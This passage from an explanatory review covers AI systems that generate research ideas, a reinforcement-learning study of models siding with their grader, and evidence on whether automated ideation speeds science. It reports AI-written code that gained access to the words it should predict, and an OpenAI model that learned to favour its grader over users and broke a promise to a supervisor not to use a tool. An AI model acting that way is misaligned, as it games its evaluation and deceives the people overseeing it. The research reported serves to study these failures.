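Several times during development, an idea changed the small language model so that it had access to the words it was supposed to predict, as had also happened with the AI Scientist. To protect the measurements, Si and colleagues rewrote the test so that the model received only the words before each prediction. They also kept the scoring code for the mathematics problem where the executor could not change it.

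They first tried an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's, which doesn't change the generator's parameters. In each round, some prompts included successful earlier ideas and asked the generator to combine them. Others included a random sample of earlier ideas and asked for something completely different. Half the prompts were of this second kind at first, and that share fell over time.

| | Starting code | Best from search | Best human result |
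|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time to reach a set error | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics came from a class of Stanford students given the same assignment, and the 0.6-point difference is too small to mean much. Human experts did far better on training time. Still, the search clearly learned from its experiments, since it did much better than generating ideas independently and keeping the best, with the same number of attempts.

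The best ideas were not always very inventive. Claude Sonnet 4.5's winning entry in mathematics removed two parts of the standard method and carefully tuned the settings. About 41% of its ideas on that problem only adjusted settings. Ideas from Sonnet and GPT-5 stopped improving early in the search, while those from Claude Opus 4.5 kept getting better.

Si and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B to generate ideas through reinforcement learning, using results from the same experiments as the reward. The average result improved, rising in mathematics from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds of 256 ideas each. This was still below the 48.0% achieved by the unchanged code, partly because ideas whose code failed counted as zero. The best idea in each round showed no clear improvement on either problem.

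Training led the generator to propose mostly simple, safe ideas. Before training, 51 of 128 ideas for the language-model problem either swapped one standard component for another or averaged the model's parameters over time. By the end, 119 of 128 did. The generator also reasoned for less time before answering. Ideas that followed longer reasoning had failed to run more often, probably because they were more complicated, so training had discouraged them.

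Training can raise the average reward without improving the best idea. Suppose a simple idea always runs and solves 50% of the problems, while an ambitious one solves 65% but its code fails half the time. Their average rewards are 50% and 32.5%, so reinforcement learning will favour the simple one. An evolutionary search would keep the ambitious idea the first time it worked. A researcher would too, because a failed attempt only uses some computing time, while a good method can be reused.

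Si and colleagues tried three remedies. They rewarded longer reasoning, penalised ideas that resembled those from the previous round, and included earlier results in the prompt. The first two kept the reasoning long and the ideas varied, but none of the three clearly improved the results. The team stopped these short trials early, so they do not rule out a better version. The evolutionary search also used much stronger models than the reinforcement learning did, so comparing them does not show that reinforcement learning would fail with Claude Opus 4.5 as the generator.

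This reward is much harder to game than a model judge, yet the ideas still became less varied. Besides a reliable measure, a training method for research would need to give extra credit for rare successes, or the generator will keep returning to whatever worked reliably. Si and colleagues did not test the winning ideas on larger models or other data, so the ideas might fail there.

### Learning to side with the grader

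Training can also change how a model behaves when it has information about its judge. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied this in OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model that tries to help the user and one that tries to please its grader will act alike as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. The researchers therefore gave the model false beliefs about what the user wanted and what the grader rewarded.

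They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automated grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured

gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it

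If a model uses the style 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was better for the task.

Højmark and colleagues repeated this at four points in one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, on average over 14 sets of coding tasks. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader.

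Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

These results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues caution that these tasks differ greatly from long projects such as automated AI research. They did not test research proposals, so their work is not direct evidence about idea generators.

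Ordinary over-optimisation is enough to explain the superfluous detail that Goel and colleagues saw, and it doesn't require the model to have any belief about who is grading. Siding with the grader does, because the model has to work out what its current judge rewards and adjust to it. If idea generators learned to do this, replacing a biased judge with a new one would help less, because they could adapt to the new judge without further training.

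The risk is probably greatest for systems built on general-purpose models that have already had a lot of reinforcement learning. ResearchAgent, for example, puts its reviewers' criteria in the generator's prompt. A model inclined to please graders might optimize for those criteria even when the user has asked for something practical. Researchers could test this by adapting the same method, teaching one copy of a generator that judges reward novelty while scientists want feasible ideas, and teaching another copy the reverse. If each copy wrote the kind of proposal it had been taught that judges prefer, the habit of pleasing graders would have carried over from programming to research ideas.

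## Whether automated ideation helps science

An agent that reliably proposed good ideas would speed up science only if scientists were short of good ideas. Supporters of automated ideation think they are, because each advance now takes far more research effort than it once did. Critics think scientists already have more ideas than they can test and more papers than they can read, so adding more would do little good and might do harm.

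### The rising cost of ideas

The supporters' case begins with economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat long-run growth as the product of two terms:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

If growth stays steady while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. Bloom and colleagues find this decline in every area they study. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has halved roughly once a decade.

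A company can run thousands of copies of an agent, while no country can keep multiplying its researchers by 18. Agents can also consider more combinations of ideas than people can. Ten thousand scientific concepts make about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. Swanson linked one such pair, fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. Some AI developers therefore expect enormous gains. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts that AI will let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. The blog post *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes and disputes his forecast.

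Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the economic argument's use of a constant growth rate as the benchmark. Doubling a chip's transistor count means adding 2,000 transistors if it starts with 2,000 and two billion if it starts with two billion, and there is no obvious reason why both should take the same effort.

A bigger problem for this debate is that economists use "idea" more broadly than the developers of ideation agents do. In the growth equation, research effort includes all the work of making an idea succeed. If an engineer spends a month on a proposal and two years getting it to work, all 25 months count as research effort. The decline could equally mean that good proposals have become rarer or that developing and testing them now takes more work. An idea generator would help much more in the first case.

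Searching more combinations also means rejecting more bad ones. Wren's ranking for Raynaud's, for example, put more than a thousand candidates ahead of fish oil. The argument for large-scale search is strongest where a computer can reject the bad candidates.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best example comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether their solutions can break down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had found a proof that they can, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time under a smooth outside force.

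In an account quoted on a blog by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI says it set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, and that they resolved Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then the agents had sent one another 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

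Checking the proof took about a fifth as long as finding it, and the outcome of the check did not depend on subjective judgment. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the proof. As in FunSearch's search for cap sets, a bad lead uses up computing time but cannot end up in the final result.

It is less clear who had the main idea. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins circulated before the announcement, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up a method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Scientific American, the two had spent about a year on an approach devised by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, using Anthropic's models to explore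 it. On August 15 they used the approach to prove that the Euler equations, a simpler version of Navier–Stokes without friction, also break down. In November they released a heavily AI-assisted proof for Navier–Stokes with no outside force.

The dispute affects how much of the ideation can be credited to the agents. They carried out the method extraordinarily fast, but if they started from the human method, they didn't do the most creative part of the work, which was finding it. In either case, people had chosen the problem and agreed on its importance decades earlier. In its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the European Mathematical Society calls the solution a milestone and notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together.

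### More papers, slower progress

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue in *Could AI slow science?* that AI companies are speeding up the production of research when the bottleneck is elsewhere. They point out that the rate of publication grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox.

Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence includes the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured, which the other side also relies on. They also cite Matt Clancy's analysis of Nobel Prizes. In 1970, 90% of the prize-winning discoveries had appeared in the previous 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015. That could mean major discoveries have become rarer, or only that they take longer to recognise. Another study they cite found that a shrinking share of papers are "disruptive", meaning that later papers cite them without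 citing the work that came before. But citation habits have changed over time, and the measure does not count AlphaFold, the system that predicts protein structures, as disruptive. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that every such measure has flaws. They consider it very clear that progress has slowed relative to the people and money going in, and less clear that it has slowed overall.

They suspect that the growing number of papers is part of the cause. A scientist can read only so many papers a year. As more are published, readers fall back on well-known work, and an unusual paper is less likely to get enough readers to change its field. Universities make this worse by counting papers when they hire and promote, which favours several safe projects over one risky one.

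If this is right, idea generators could do harm even when their ideas are sound. They would add to the number of papers, and some generators, including ResearchAgent, start from already prominent work. Different models also tend to produce similar ideas, so many laboratories could end up working on the same few ideas.

The argument is weakest on what caused the slowdown. Scientists may instead have already made the easy discoveries, in which case they need a more powerful search. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that this can explain a slowdown within a field at most, because better tools keep opening new fields with easy problems of their own. AI agents might also ease the shortage of attention, since they can read every new paper. That would help unusual work only if the agents could tell which of it was good, and models have a poor record of judging untested ideas.

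Kapoor and Narayanan also object that a good score can prolong the use of a bad theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the motions of the planets very accurately. Whenever an observation did not fit, they added another small circle, called an epicycle, to a planet's path. The theory that put the Sun at the centre was about as accurate but much simpler. A feedback loop that rewarded only accurate predictions would not have favoured the simpler theory, and could have gone on improving the epicycles.

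### Verifiable and open-ended research

The Navier–Stokes result came more than a year after that essay, and it shows that agents can do much more than produce minor papers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. They are testing whether agents can do AI research without a ready-made measure of success. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected leading agents' papers.

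This is compatible with TasteVal, where the best model used computing time more efficiently than experts did, because TasteVal supplied the problem and a quick score. But a first round of papers is limited evidence about a technology that is changing quickly, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

They also disagree with people who treat a bottleneck as the end of the discussion. If AI makes it much faster to find possible drugs but clinical trials still take years, they ask whether testing can become faster too, for example through computer simulation or changes to how regulators work. On this view, idea generators could become very useful, but much of the work needed to make them so lies outside ideation.

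### Evidence from millions of papers

Most studies of AI's effects on science as a whole cover every kind of AI, not just agents that generate ideas. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026, covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. The researchers used a language model to identify the papers that relied on AI, then compared scientists who used AI with those who did not.

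| Measure | Scientists who used AI |
|---|---|
| Papers published | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations received | 4.84 times as many |
| Time to becoming a project leader | 1.37 years shorter |

Across science as a whole, however, AI use was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists working on related questions. These differences are much smaller than the career gains, but they apply to whole fields.

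The blog post *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* stresses that these are associations. Scientists who adopt AI may already be more ambitious or better funded, and might have published more without it.

The study also offers little evidence about idea generators in particular. It covers several eras of AI, including long periods when scientists used AI mainly to find patterns in data. The researchers attribute the narrowing to scientists moving toward the areas with the most data, where such tools work best. This explanation may not apply to a language model that proposes ideas, because it relies on papers more than datasets. Such a model could still narrow research by proposing the same ideas repeatedly.

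*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports more favourable results. Papers that used AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and received more citations in the short and long term. The size of the advantage depended on how researchers used AI, with high novelty and impact in work that adapted it closely to the field's own problems rather than just importing a tool.

These two findings can both be true, because papers can each differ from earlier work and still be about the same few topics, just as a set of AI proposals can be new without being varied. The novelty study also leaves out uses of AI that do not appear in publication records, which would usually include asking a chatbot for research ideas.

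The best evidence on language models themselves concerns writing. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2026; first published in *Science* in December 2025) uses about two million papers from three preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review. Kusumegi and colleagues searched each abstract for wording typical of language models, and tracked authors' output before and after such wording first appeared in their abstracts. Authors who seemed to have adopted a model posted about a third more papers on arXiv, the largest of these servers, and over 50% more on the other two.

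Quality was harder to assess. Among papers written without a model, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a journal or at a conference, but among papers written with one, they were less likely to be. Reviewers who once took sophisticated writing as a sign of careful work can no longer rely on it. But the wording of an abstract may not show whether a model supplied the idea, since a model may polish the text without contributing to the idea, or supply the idea without affecting the text.

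*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 for changes in language and for deeper changes in the diversity of topics within each discipline, the structure of papers and the connections between them. The papers covered computer science, mathematics, physics, and the health and life sciences. The title states the conclusion, but the data end before the more capable agents of 2026, and a new way of finding ideas would take time to affect published work.

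A widely discussed study that seemed to offer much more direct evidence should not count for either side, because MIT has disavowed it. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool for proposing new materials had greatly increased discoveries at a large company. In 2025 MIT said that it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

A better test would be to give idea generators to randomly chosen laboratories and compare their results with those of the other laboratories a few years later. Without such a test, it is hard to separate the effect of AI-generated ideas from the effects of faster writing, coding and data analysis.

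### The load on reviewers

People still have to check the extra papers, whatever is producing them. arXiv relies on volunteer moderators to decide whether a submission meets basic scholarly standards. Its September submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in 2016 to 20,569 in 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced a limit, reports that the September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators.

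Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what rate is reasonable for authors who use AI. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers, which can delay everyone else's by days or weeks. arXiv also reported more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of authors splitting one study into several papers.

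Even with the author cap in place, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap may still have had some effect, because the total might otherwise have risen further. The physics blogger telescoper (2026) noticed that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can avoid it by taking turns submitting.

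Avasthi (2026) objects that by limiting submissions, arXiv has tied the growth of the scientific record to the time its volunteer moderators can spare. A researcher who uses AI and laboratory automation may now get from a question to a result in days, and even rejected submissions count toward the limit. The objection has some force, since the limit slows productive scientists as much as careless ones. But removing the limit would not give moderators more time to tell the two apart.

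Theoretical computer science faces a similar problem, though the papers are better. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, writes that AI is more frequently doing almost all of the work behind results as good as those in papers at the field's major conferences. STOC, one of those conferences, adopted new rules for 2027. Its *Explaining the New Policies* gives the reasons, including that authors can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone wanted a solution.

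The conference limits each author to five submissions, publishes every submission and requires authors' names. One author must record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two years before 2027. Its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. In early November, the public list on STOC's website showed 1,665. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, each member's share would rise from about 24 papers to about 50, though outside reviewers take on some of this work. Submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

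None of these counts measures how many ideas came from a model. An author may have used AI to write a paper, run its experiments or prove a theorem that a person proposed. The rise could also include good research that would otherwise have taken longer. The counts do show that research output can grow much faster than the number of people available to judge it. STOC's experience suggests that automatic proof checking would remove only part of the reviewing work, because the committee would still have to decide whether a theorem is interesting enough for one of a limited number of places.

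### When ideas are nearly free

A simple example shows what cheaper ideas would be worth if testing stayed expensive. Suppose a laboratory spends $1,000 developing each idea and $9,000 testing it, and one idea in 20 works. (All the figures are invented.) If g is the cost of ideas for each test, t is the cost of the test and q is the share of tested ideas that work, then

cost per success = (g + t) / q

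For this laboratory, that is $10,000 / 0.05, or $200,000. Now suppose an agent supplies unlimited ideas and a judge chooses which to test, both at no cost.

| Source and selection of ideas | Tested ideas that work | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| People, as before | 5% | $200,000 |
| Agent, equally good ideas, no selection | 5% | $180,000 |
| Agent, slightly worse ideas, no selection | 4% | $225,000 |
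| Agent, equally good ideas, weak judge | 6% | $149,000 |
| Agent, equally good ideas, strong judge | 17% | $52,000 |

The weak judge approves 55% of the good ideas and 45% of the bad ones, while the strong judge approves 80% of the good and 20% of the bad. Bad ideas outnumber good ones by 19 to one, so even the strong judge approves more bad ideas than good ones.

Free ideas alone save only 10%, and if the agent's ideas are slightly worse than people's, the laboratory loses money. In the execution study, reviewers had rated the AI ideas higher than the human ones in advance, so a laboratory relying on such ratings might not have expected that loss. With a good judge, free ideas become very valuable because the laboratory can discard most of them at no cost, which it could not afford to do at $1,000 an idea. Even with a perfect judge, each success would cost at least $9,000, since it needs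 at least one test.

*Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, a series of blog posts, multiplies the productivity of four stages of research and concludes that the weakest stage limits the whole. But doubling any factor in a product doubles the total, however small the others are, so this formula would make faster ideation just as valuable as faster testing. Adding the costs, as in the example, is closer to what critics such as Kapoor and Narayanan have in mind.

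Their argument also depends on how much each test costs. At $10 per test, even the agent with slightly worse ideas would achieve a success for $250, so the laboratory could test everything without a judge. Agents that search for proofs or programs often have test costs close to this. At $9 million per test, which is more like a clinical trial, testing free ideas with no selection would cost $180 million per success, and the strong judge would reduce that to about $52 million. The $1,000 that the laboratory once spent on each idea would hardly affect the total.
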